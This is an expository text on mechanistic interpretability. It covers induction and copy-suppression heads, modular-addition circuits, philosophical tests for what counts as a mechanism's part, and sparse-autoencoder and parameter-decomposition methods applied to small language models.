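The *QK circuit* is the computation that runs through $W_{QK}$ and determines which positions the head attends to. The *OV circuit* runs through $W_{OV}$ and determines what the head passes on from those positions. Each "circuit" is half of one head. In a model with a single layer, a researcher can write each half as a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each QK entry measures how strongly one token attends to another, and each OV entry measures how much attending to one token raises the logit of another.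 With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

Dividing the head into these halves predicts a particular mistake, which is one reason to think that they are real parts of the head and not just a convenient way to write the formula. Suppose a head helps a one-layer model complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". In both cases the head attends back to "keep", and the OV circuit receives only "keep", so it has to make both "mind" and "bay" more likely each time, including in the wrong completions "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights of one-layer models.

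### How two heads complete "blue chair red blue"

Suppose a model reads "blue chair red blue", with one token per word, and should continue with "chair". At the final "blue", an induction head must give the position of "chair" a high match score. The word "chair" doesn't itself match "blue", so the match has to come from the previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has already added a transformed copy of the first "blue" to the residual stream at "chair".

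If $e_j$ is the starting vector of the token at position $j$, the part of the induction head's score that depends on this copy is

$$e_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{induction}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{previous}}\, e_{j-1}$$

The formula compares the current token with the token *before* each candidate position. Suppose that the result is 4 when the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. (These numbers are invented.)

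| Token | Token before it | Score from the final "blue" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| chair | blue | 4 | 0.948 |
| red | chair | 0 | 0.017 |
| blue | red | 0 | 0.017 |

Since $e^4$ is about 54.6, the weight on "chair" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 3), or about 0.95. The OV circuit's input is then mostly "chair", and if the circuit copies its input, the logit for "chair" goes up. Without the previous-token head, all four scores would be 0 and "chair" would get a quarter of the attention. A weaker match, with a score of 2, would give "chair" a weight of only 0.71.

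Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement *K-composition*, because the earlier head changes the later head's keys. In the two-layer, attention-only model they studied, they found significant K-composition between one head in the first layer and several in the second. If this account is right, the product of matrices in the formula above should match each token with itself, and the OV circuit should copy. They tested both predictions by looking at each matrix's eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises itself, so a matrix that copies should have mostly positive ones. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. But Elhage and colleagues warn that such a matrix can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it receives, so the measure shows copying only on average.

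*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post from Redwood Research, tested the account more strictly on another two-layer attention-only model. When the researchers fed the model's two induction heads unrelated text, its loss (prediction error) rose from 0.160 to 0.213 on a set of tokens where induction is especially helpful. They then restored only the inputs that the heads should use under a given hypothesis, and measured how much of the lost performance returned.

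| What the induction heads receive from the real text | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Only what the two-head account mentions | 35% |
| Also the effects of the other first-layer heads, using attention patterns from unrelated text | 62% |
| Also the two preceding tokens, for queries and keys | 76% |
| Also a correction for three first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 86% |

The two-head account did best on the values, where it recovered 90% by itself, and worst on the queries, where it recovered 51%. So it describes fairly well what these heads copy but leaves out much of what determines where they attend. Even in this tiny model, the heads use more than the two-head circuit, which is the simplest structure that could do the job. They seem to use several preceding tokens, which would let them attend more to places where a longer phrase matches. They also use the output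 of other first-layer heads, some of which mostly attend to copies of the current token.

### One name with two definitions

The account above defines an induction head *structurally*, as a head that uses a match supplied by an earlier head to find what to copy. This is hard to check in a large model, which has MLPs and many more layers between the heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* therefore uses a *behavioural* definition. Researchers show the model a random sequence of tokens twice, and a head qualifies if it attends from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot do well merely by attending to plausible next words.

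*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for the attention half of this test. If the sequence has $N$ tokens before it repeats, and $\alpha(p \to q)$ is the attention from position $p$ to position $q$, the score is

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \alpha(N+t \to t+1)$$

A perfect head would score 1. *What Survives the Reset* applies the label above 0.3.

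A head can pass this test with a different structure. In a model that adds position vectors to the stream, an earlier head could copy the position of the first "blue" to the second, and the later head could then attend to the position after the first "blue". *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that heads can also pass while having quite different roles on real text. In GPT-2 small, Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are in the top 10% on both attention and copying, and so are heads 5.5 and 6.9, which are Induction Heads in the indirect-object circuit. On sentences about Mary and John, the Induction Heads help signal which name is repeated, while the Name Movers copy the other name. The post suggests that these heads do induction on random text because it contains nothing else they could respond to. In the comments, its author adds that some heads depend heavily on distant context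 and still score low.

Inspecting one head's weights also cannot establish that it is an induction head. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) measured how much each head's matching depends on position, in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Heads with less dependence had higher induction scores, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. But the structural definition requires an earlier head to supply the match, so even a head with ideal weights for matching content would not be an induction head without one.

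Researchers also disagree about whether the attention half of the behavioural test is enough. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that it is, because nearly all heads copy to some degree, so copying does little to distinguish induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a QK-only measure identified the training examples that promote induction less well than a measure covering the whole head. These findings are compatible, since attention may be the better way to identify induction heads but cannot explain their whole contribution. Attending to "chair" doesn't help unless the head also passes "chair" on.

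Induction heads also differ somewhat in what they do. Saanum (2025) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B on sequences where a token had occurred several times with different successors. Some induction heads favoured the first successor, some the last, and some favoured different successors depending on the tokens before each match. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates heads that copy a single token from heads that carry a whole word. It tells them apart by patching a head's output into a new context. If the patch made both the next copied token and the one after it more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word.

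*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The evidence was strong and causal in small attention-only models but mainly correlational in large ones. Later work weakened the proposal, at least for learning a task from a few examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that ablating function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task, harmed this ability more than ablating induction heads did. Some function-vector heads had started training as induction heads, so a researcher who looked only at early checkpoints might have given them the wrong role.

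Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on ordinary text, either alone or mixed with short, repeated random sequences. With the same compute, adding the repeated sequences raised induction scores but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Ablating the top 2% of induction heads did the most relative damage in the models trained only on ordinary text. A model can therefore have more induction activity but depend on it less, so the score alone does not measure how much a head matters.

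### A head that suppresses copying

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the right answer in sentences about Mary and John. *Copy Suppression* explains this apparently unhelpful behaviour by a role the head plays on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because the word has just occurred. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In a sample from the 5% of completions the head affected most, 80% fitted this description.

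The two halves of head 10.7 have much the same roles as those of an induction head, but they compare and output different things. An induction head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. Head 10.7 compares the token the model is about to predict with the token *at* each earlier position, and its output lowers that token's logit, whereas an induction head's output raises it.

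To check the QK half, the researchers made a table with a row for each token the model might be predicting and a column for each token it might attend to. In 95.72% of rows, the predicted token itself had the highest score. The pattern was much weaker when they replaced the predicted token's vector with the current token's. This suggests that the head was not simply attending to copies of the current token, which might have produced a similar table because GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them as outputs. For the OV half, the researchers calculated how attending to a single token changes the logits. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. On real text, the figure was 78.24% when the head attended strongly to a token.

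These tables describe the head's weights under idealised conditions, with one token at a time. To find out how much of the head's work on real text they account for, the researchers built a stripped-down version of the head. It attended only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and from each of these it kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's logit. They replaced everything else with its average. Then they compared the model's predictions with and without this change, using KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

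$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{stripped}}$ is the divergence from the normal predictions when the stripped-down head replaces the real one, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the divergence when the average replaces the head's whole direct effect. The stripped-down head kept 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only the OV half kept 81.1%, and restricting only the QK half kept 95.2%.

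The figure depends on what one measures.

| Measure | Share of the head's effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss, with help and harm cancelling out | 82% |
| Size of the change in loss, whether helpful or harmful | 45% |
| Change in predictions, under a harsher test that also restricts the queries | 25%, or 61% after an adjustment |

The head improves the model's predictions on average, but it harms them almost as often as it helps. Copy suppression explains the average benefit well but explains much less of the head's effect on individual predictions. When the researchers applied the same restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many of those also kept more than half of their effect. None kept as much as head 10.7 under the combined test, so the account captures something distinctive about this head. But much of the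 76.9% may be due to the test's leniency.

The weights also suggested a better description of the role. In 42% of the cases examined, the token that the head attended to was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". So the head suppresses words related to the token it attends to as well as exact copies. It also had the highest score of any head in the model for *anti-induction*, which means lowering the logit of the token that would continue a repeated random sequence. The same mechanism seems to account for both "negative name mover" and "anti-induction head" behaviour, which had looked like two different jobs.

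### Adding numbers on a clock

To find out whether a role determines which parts realise it, researchers need to compare many networks that do the same thing. Modular addition is a convenient task because a small network can learn it perfectly and the correct answers are known. In addition modulo 12, for example, 8 + 7 is 3, because the count starts again after 12, as it does on a clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, using the sine and cosine of $wa$ for a number $a$. It then combines the two inputs with a rule from trigonometry:

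$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

A matching rule gives the sine. The logit of each possible answer $c$ is then roughly a sum of $\cos w(a+b-c)$ terms, and this sum is greatest when $c$ is the right answer.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours. If the numbers went around it once, in order, the right answer would score 1 and the answer next to it would score 0.998. The network used five circles, which the numbers go around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2. A sum of waves at these five frequencies accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's logits, and removing any of the five seriously harmed its performance. Researchers often call this a *Fourier* solution because it represents numbers by waves of different frequencies.

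Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some small networks that add numbers also place them on circles but seem to combine them differently. Until then, the solution above had looked like the way all small networks add. The paper calls that solution the *clock*, because it adds angles as one adds hours. A *pizza* network instead averages the two points. The average lies inside the circle, in the direction halfway between the inputs, so the network then has to double that angle to get the sum.

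On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The clock solution adds these angles to get 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The pizza solution finds the angle halfway between them, 225°, and doubles it to get the same answer. Neurons can approximate the doubling because $|\cos u| - |\sin u|$ roughly follows $\cos 2u$, and two neurons that set negative values to zero can together compute an absolute value.

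The two solutions predict different weaknesses. In an ideal version of each, the logits from one circle are proportional to

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor comes from the averaging. Two points on opposite sides of the circle average to almost zero, so that circle gives a pizza network little information about their sum. Modulo 59, for instance, two numbers that are 29 apart get a factor of only 0.03 on a circle that the numbers go around once, but 0.999 on a circle that they go around twice, so the second circle can provide the information missing from the first. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence on $a - b$ in networks that gave every position equal attention, while networks with ordinary attention behaved more like clocks. Small changes to the architecture could switch a network from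 one solution to the other, and some networks seemed to use several solutions at once.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks, which had looked like a clear case of multiple realisation, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. They argue that earlier researchers had read too much into differences between neurons. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number between 0 and 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but waves can do something similar. Each wave peaks near a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, which narrows down the possible answers, and several waves with different spacings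 leave only one. McCracken and colleagues also predicted that the number of frequencies a deep network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experimental results were consistent with this.

Whether this removes the multiple realisation depends on the level of description. In the 2025 account, clocks and pizzas combine several frequencies to find one answer in the same way. But the account is too abstract to show whether a network obtains each frequency's contribution by multiplying sines and cosines or by averaging two points. Networks can therefore share a role and the steps one level below it, yet differ in the parts that carry out those steps.

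Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between *weak universality*, where separately trained models learn the same algorithm, and *strong universality*, where they also learn the same internal representations. They think the evidence is better for weak universality. If only weak universality holds, even a complete account of one model may not carry over to another, and researchers would have to look for the realising parts again in each model.

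### When is something a part, and when is it just a background condition?

The heads above depend on things that we would not count as their realising parts. For example, the induction head stops copying if the computer loses power, but the power supply is not part of how the head copies. Philosophers have looked for a general way to distinguish realising parts from these background conditions.

The best-known proposal is the *mutual manipulability* test from Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007), which *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) sets out and then criticises. Suppose a system does G, and one of its parts, X, does F. Under Craver's test, X's doing F belongs to the mechanism for G if one can change G by changing F and can also change F by changing G. If neither is possible, X's activity is irrelevant. Requiring both directions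 is meant to exclude two kinds of activity that are not part of the mechanism. Stopping a person's heart would stop her performing a word-completion task, but starting the task does not make her heart beat, so the heart is a background condition. Extra blood flow to the brain accompanies mental tasks, but preventing the increase does not stop a person from performing them, so Craver excludes that too.

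For the previous-token head, the test's result depends on how we change the whole, which here is the copying. Suppose we turn off the copying in "blue chair red blue" by changing the last word to "green". The head's contribution at "chair" stays the same, because in these models later words cannot affect earlier positions, so the head looks like background, as the heart did. But if we turn off the copying by changing the *first* word to "green", the head's contribution at "chair" changes too, and the head looks like a part.

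A deeper objection is that one cannot change the whole without directly changing its parts. Craver required *ideal* interventions, which may affect a part only through their effect on the whole. But what a whole does consists of what its parts do. Anything that stops an induction head from copying must change its queries, keys, values or weights directly, rather than by first changing the copying. If ideal interventions on wholes are impossible, a test that requires them is either absurd or empty, depending on how one reads its logic.

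In 2021, Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied with a revised test. They no longer treat the activity of the whole as something to intervene on. Instead, they describe it by its input and its output, and count something as a part if it lies causally between the two. Three experiments are together enough to establish this:

- With the input present, inhibiting the part changes or prevents the output.
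- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- When the input does lead to the output, the part is active.

They add that the activity in all three experiments must be of the same kind and in a similar range. Interpretability researchers already run close equivalents of these experiments. Noising a component inhibits its normal contribution, denoising stimulates it, and recording a normal run shows whether it is active. The matching condition is also a reason to prefer resample ablation to zero ablation, which can push a component outside its normal range.

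Baumgartner and Casini think the revision gives up what made the original attractive, because it turns the relation between a whole and its parts into ordinary causation and can show that something is a part but never that it isn't. Craver and his colleagues accept that a part can fail the test. Removing one kidney may have no effect because the other compensates, yet both are parts of the mechanism that regulates the blood. The same must be true of a Name Mover Head with a good backup. A failed test therefore never justifies leaving a component out, but a researcher who wants a circuit without superfluous heads needs a reason to exclude them.

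The three experiments can also mislead if they are run under different conditions. Suppose a head responds to a repeated name only in questions and affects the answer only in statements. A researcher who chose a separate prompt to suit each experiment might get three positive results, even though the head never carries information about the repeated name to the answer. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case with this structure. They propose keeping the conditions the same, blocking the other routes, and checking whether the input still affects the output through the part being tested. Path patching can do this in a transformer.

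They propose using the original objection, that nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, to define which parts belong to a mechanism. A part belongs if it is in a smallest possible set of parts such that every cause of the whole's activity also affects at least one part in the set, however many further causes one considers. Both kidneys meet this definition. For an animal, one can never be sure of having considered all the causes, so the conclusion is always provisional. The causes are easier to identify in a network, because its code lists everything that feeds into a head.

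It is less clear whether the weights count as parts. Craver and his co-authors discuss the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the axle of the pedals. Pedalling does not change the bracket, but the bicycle would not move without it. They count it as a part of the mechanism, while Baumgartner and Casini's theory does not. On any single run, a head's weight matrices are like the bracket, because the text changes the queries, keys and values but not the weights. If such standing conditions can never be parts, then only the activity passing through the QK and OV matrices realises the head's role, not the matrices themselves. But Baumgartner and Casini object that counting all standing conditions as parts would make gravity and road friction parts of cycling.

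They point out that one could avoid this by admitting only standing conditions that are physically parts of the bicycle, but that Craver and his co-authors cannot do so because their account replaces the bicycle with inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers don't need to drop the head, because it has definite boundaries that include its four matrices and exclude the power supply. The same restriction means that the previous-token head is not one of the induction head's realising parts, however much the induction head depends on it, because it lies outside the induction head. Both heads lie inside the model, and together they realise its ability to continue a repetition.

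## What if the role is spread across neurons and attention heads?

An attention head is convenient to explain because it has definite boundaries, but nothing in training keeps roles within those boundaries. Gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the error, so a computation may use part of one neuron or run through several heads. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, observe that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that many of the neurons would have no single job.

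### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. "Detects cats or cars" describes when this neuron is active, but no ability of the network obviously needs such a detector. On Cummins's definition, the neuron as a whole therefore has no obvious function, although it may contribute to several.

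The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more features (here, properties of the input) than it has dimensions, if it gives them directions that overlap slightly. Braun and colleagues test their method on a toy model from 2022 that does this. It squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

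ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose there are five features and only two dimensions, and the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72° apart. (This is an idealised version, with directions of length 1 and a bias $b$ of −0.31.)

| Features present | Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Output for 3 | Output for 4 | Output for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
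| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the bias removes the overlap with the neighbouring directions, and the output indicates the right feature. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, the output indicates feature 2, which is absent, instead of features 1 and 3. Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Many properties of text rarely do, since most passages are not about basketball or written in German.

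A researcher who recorded only one of the two dimensions would see it respond to at least four of the five features. That dimension would look polysemantic even though the network has a separate direction for each feature.

Attention heads can share work too. In a small language model discussed below, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and other heads in the same layer also attend to that token. Describing the first head as the "previous-token head" would leave out the others' share of the work.

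### Looking for directions in the activations

If features are directions rather than neurons, researchers can try to find the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that they train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For an activation vector $x$, a standard version is

$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

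Each unit $i$ has an activation $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$, which usually has length 1. In the loss, the squared distance penalises reconstruction errors and the other term penalises activity, so that most units stay at zero on any one input. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active units and a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the activity penalty and keep only the most active units.

A *transcoder* has the same form but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP and has to predict the MLP's output:

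$$\text{loss} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

An autoencoder describes what the network represents at one point, while a transcoder replaces a step of the computation. Each unit in a *cross-layer* transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs.

These methods have taught researchers a lot about what networks represent, but the units they find depend on how many units the researchers allow. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 512 units and found one for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An autoencoder with 4,096 units had three in its place. One responded mostly to digits in base64, one mostly to letters, and one to strings that encoded ordinary text. Researchers call it *feature splitting* when several narrower units replace a broad one.

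The loss encourages splitting. Suppose the model has perpendicular directions for "base64" and "digit", both with strength 1. Two general units can represent a base64 digit with a penalty of 2λ. A single specialised unit that points halfway between the two directions can represent it equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about 1.41λ. So an autoencoder with spare units can lower its loss by adding specialised ones, whether or not the network has separate machinery for base64 digits. At the extreme, it could memorise the data by giving every training example its own unit.

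A transcoder may also fail to explain how an MLP works, even if its outputs are right, because it may reach them in another way. It is usually much wider than the MLP it replaces and may have a different nonlinearity, so it can compute things that the MLP could not. Researchers have also found it difficult to extend such methods to attention layers.

### Dividing the weights instead

*Parameter decomposition* divides a network's weights rather than its activations. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. No single neuron or layer contains the fact, but one can list how much each weight contributes to storing it. This list is a single direction in the space of all the weights. Removing these contributions should not change the output on inputs unrelated to the sky.

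Lists that long are expensive to work with, so later methods start with one weight matrix at a time. They write the matrix $W$ as a sum of *subcomponents*, plus a small remainder $\Delta$:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta, \qquad (u_c v_c^\top)\,x = (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so all it can do is measure how far the input $x$ points along $v_c$ and add that amount of $u_c$ to the output. You can think of $v_c$ as the direction it reads from and $u_c$ as the direction it writes to.

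The method handles superposition by allowing more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The matrix $W$ in the toy model above has rank two, so two subcomponents are enough to rebuild it, but most inputs would then need both. Five subcomponents, one for each feature, also add up to $W$, and an input with a single feature needs only one of them. When Braun and colleagues applied their original method to a trained version of the toy model, it found one component for each feature.

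*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that this method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for larger networks, and introduces a more practical successor. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a further version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which works on a whole language model, though a small one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues describe it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

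### Removing the rest in any combination

A matrix can be split into rank-one subcomponents in infinitely many ways, and most of these splits don't help explain how the network works. VPD therefore trains the subcomponents to meet four requirements.

| Demand | How training enforces it |
|---|---|
| The subcomponents add up to the original weights | a penalty on the size of the remainder $\Delta$ |
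| Few of them are needed on any input | a penalty on total causal importance |
| The rest are removable in any combination | penalties for changes in the model's output under random and adversarial removal |
| Each of them is simple | the limit to rank one, and an extra penalty on frequent use |

The *causal importance* of a subcomponent, $g$, is a number between 0 and 1 for each position in the text. A second network looks at the model's activations and predicts it. If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent must stay at full strength. If $g$ is 0, one should be able to remove it entirely, partly or not at all. In general, training multiplies the subcomponent by

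$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

and the output should stay about the same for every choice of $r$ for every subcomponent. The remainder $\Delta$ always has an importance of 0.

If we only remove all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together and check the output, we can miss effects that cancel. Suppose one subcomponent raises the logit for "Mary" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so by this test we would call both unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 3, so both are important under VPD's stricter requirement.

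The stricter demand also discourages splitting. Suppose training replaced one subcomponent with three near-copies and counted each as important on a different third of the inputs. With only the right copy active, the output would be correct, and $\Delta$ could cancel the excess so that the total still matched the original weights. But the output would also have to stay correct whether the other two copies and $\Delta$ were kept or removed. Keeping all three copies and removing $\Delta$ would make the contribution about three times too large.

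Nobody can test every combination, so VPD samples them. It chooses some values of $r$ at random and finds others through an adversarial search, which repeatedly adjusts $r$ in the direction that most damages the output. Random values alone are not enough, because when Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial part, a search could find combinations that made the output worse than random.

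The extra penalty for simplicity addresses a less obvious failure, in which one rank-one matrix does two unrelated jobs. The researchers saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one thing when its input pointed strongly along $v_c$ and another when it pointed the opposite way. The ordinary importance penalty does not favour separating the two jobs, because it is the same for one subcomponent that is fully important at 500 of 1,000 positions as for two that are each fully important at 250. The extra penalty grows roughly as $s \log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of positions at which a subcomponent is important, so it is about 4,480 for the single subcomponent but only 3,990 for the pair.

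### What the method found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a 67-million-parameter transformer with four layers and six attention heads per layer. They left out the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back, so the decomposition covers about 28 million parameters in 24 matrices.

Training left about 10,000 of the 38,912 allowed subcomponents in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token position. That is fewer than nine per matrix, although most of the matrices could have a rank of up to 768. Many subcomponents have recognisable triggers. For example, one in a layer 1 key matrix responds to the word "it", and one in a value matrix in the same layer responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but".

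To find out how much of the model's ability the subcomponents capture, the researchers ran the model with different sets of them and measured its loss on new text. For each set, they found the point in the original model's training when it had the same loss. The share of training compute used by that point is the share that the set recovers.

| Active subcomponents (without $\Delta$) | Loss | Training compute recovered |
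|---|---|---|
| The original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% shows only that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights, which is not much of an achievement. The lower figures come from testing whether the important subcomponents are enough, and in those tests the model performs as it did early in training. Compute recovered is a harsh measure, because late in training a model needs a lot of compute for a small improvement. A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means the model gives the correct next token about 20% less probability on a typical prediction. The only comparable figure the researchers found was 10%, for a version of GPT-4 with one layer replaced by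 an autoencoder with 16 million units, but the two models may have had very different amounts of training relative to their size.

It is also odd that the model does better when the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are present at random strengths than when they are absent, so they must contribute something. This may be partly because training used random and adversarial strengths and never directly rewarded good performance from the important subcomponents alone.

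Longer adversarial searches give worse results. The researchers let the search alter only what VPD had labelled unimportant, and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's generated text still makes some sense, but by 160 steps its predictions are unrelated to the original ones. So the subcomponents do not meet the requirement that the rest can be removed in any combination. They nearly meet it for random combinations, and for bad combinations that a short search can find.

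Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, idle subcomponents add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. If 1,000 of them each move a logit up or down by 0.01 at random, the total will typically be about 0.3. But a search that keeps only those that move it up can produce a total of about 5, even though the network was not using any of them. To make such totals harder to reach, they require the search to use the same strength for each subcomponent across a whole batch of 128 texts, so noise peculiar to a single text cannot explain the collapse. They do not know how much robustness to require, but they suspect that a better decomposition could be substantially more robust than this one.

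### One previous-token role in several heads

The clearest case of a role that crosses the boundaries between heads is in layer 1. A layer's query matrix is really the query matrices of all its heads stacked together, and the same is true of its key matrix. A query subcomponent therefore reads one direction $v$ from the residual stream but writes something for every head. For head $h$, the match score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ becomes a sum over pairs of query subcomponents $c$ and key subcomponents $c'$ (leaving out $\Delta$ and a constant scaling):

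$$s_{ij}^{h} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\;\big(u_c^{h\top} R_{i-j}\, u_{c'}^{h}\big)\;(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

Here $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, which is how this model encodes order. The middle factor comes from the weights alone and shows how strongly a given pair pulls a given head's attention to a given distance.

Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 have the largest weights in their matrices and are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. In several heads, the pair's middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. Both subcomponents have their largest weights in head 1, which puts 60% of its attention on the previous token, but they also have substantial weights in other heads.

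The researchers tested this with ablation. Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. When they removed only this pair's contribution from the match scores, the attention to recent tokens disappeared across the heads. So one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent perform the role in all of these heads, though it is easiest to see in head 1.

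Several heads that attend to the same place may still copy different information from it. Their OV circuits, which determine what each head passes on, seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, which would let the layer carry forward more than a single head could. But this evidence is weak, because the overlap between heads was close to what one would expect from random matrices.

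The label "previous-token role" is also slightly too simple, because the pair favours recent tokens in general. The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, 119, which responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to such tokens further back. In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating many circuits that are active at every position. A subcomponent in use 96.7% of the time could easily combine several jobs that VPD cannot separate.

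### Six subcomponents or 150?

The experiments on layer 1 show what these subcomponents do, but not what the rest of the model uses them for. To follow a computation from beginning to end, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at how the model completes "The princess lost", where it gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They ran two searches for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. In one, the set only had to preserve the prediction with all other subcomponents removed. In the other, it also had to do so when some of the others were kept, chosen at random or adversarially.

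| | Simple search | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents in the circuit | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with the rest removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability with the rest at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Probability with the rest chosen adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The circuit's six subcomponents are easy to explain. Two in the first MLP respond to "princess", and two in the last attention layer carry the word's female gender to the position of "lost". The remaining two, in a later MLP, respond to "lost" and make a pronoun such as "her" more likely. The last attention layer attends to "princess" through query and key subcomponents that are active almost everywhere, so a general mechanism for attending to the previous token has a specific use here. The same six subcomponents also work for "The lady lost".

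But the circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, which suggests that it leaves something out. The model also has subcomponents that favour other words, and others that counteract them. If the search removes the counteracting subcomponents but keeps the ones that favour other words, another word becomes more likely than "her". The six subcomponents in the circuit are enough to produce the answer, but the whole model uses many more.

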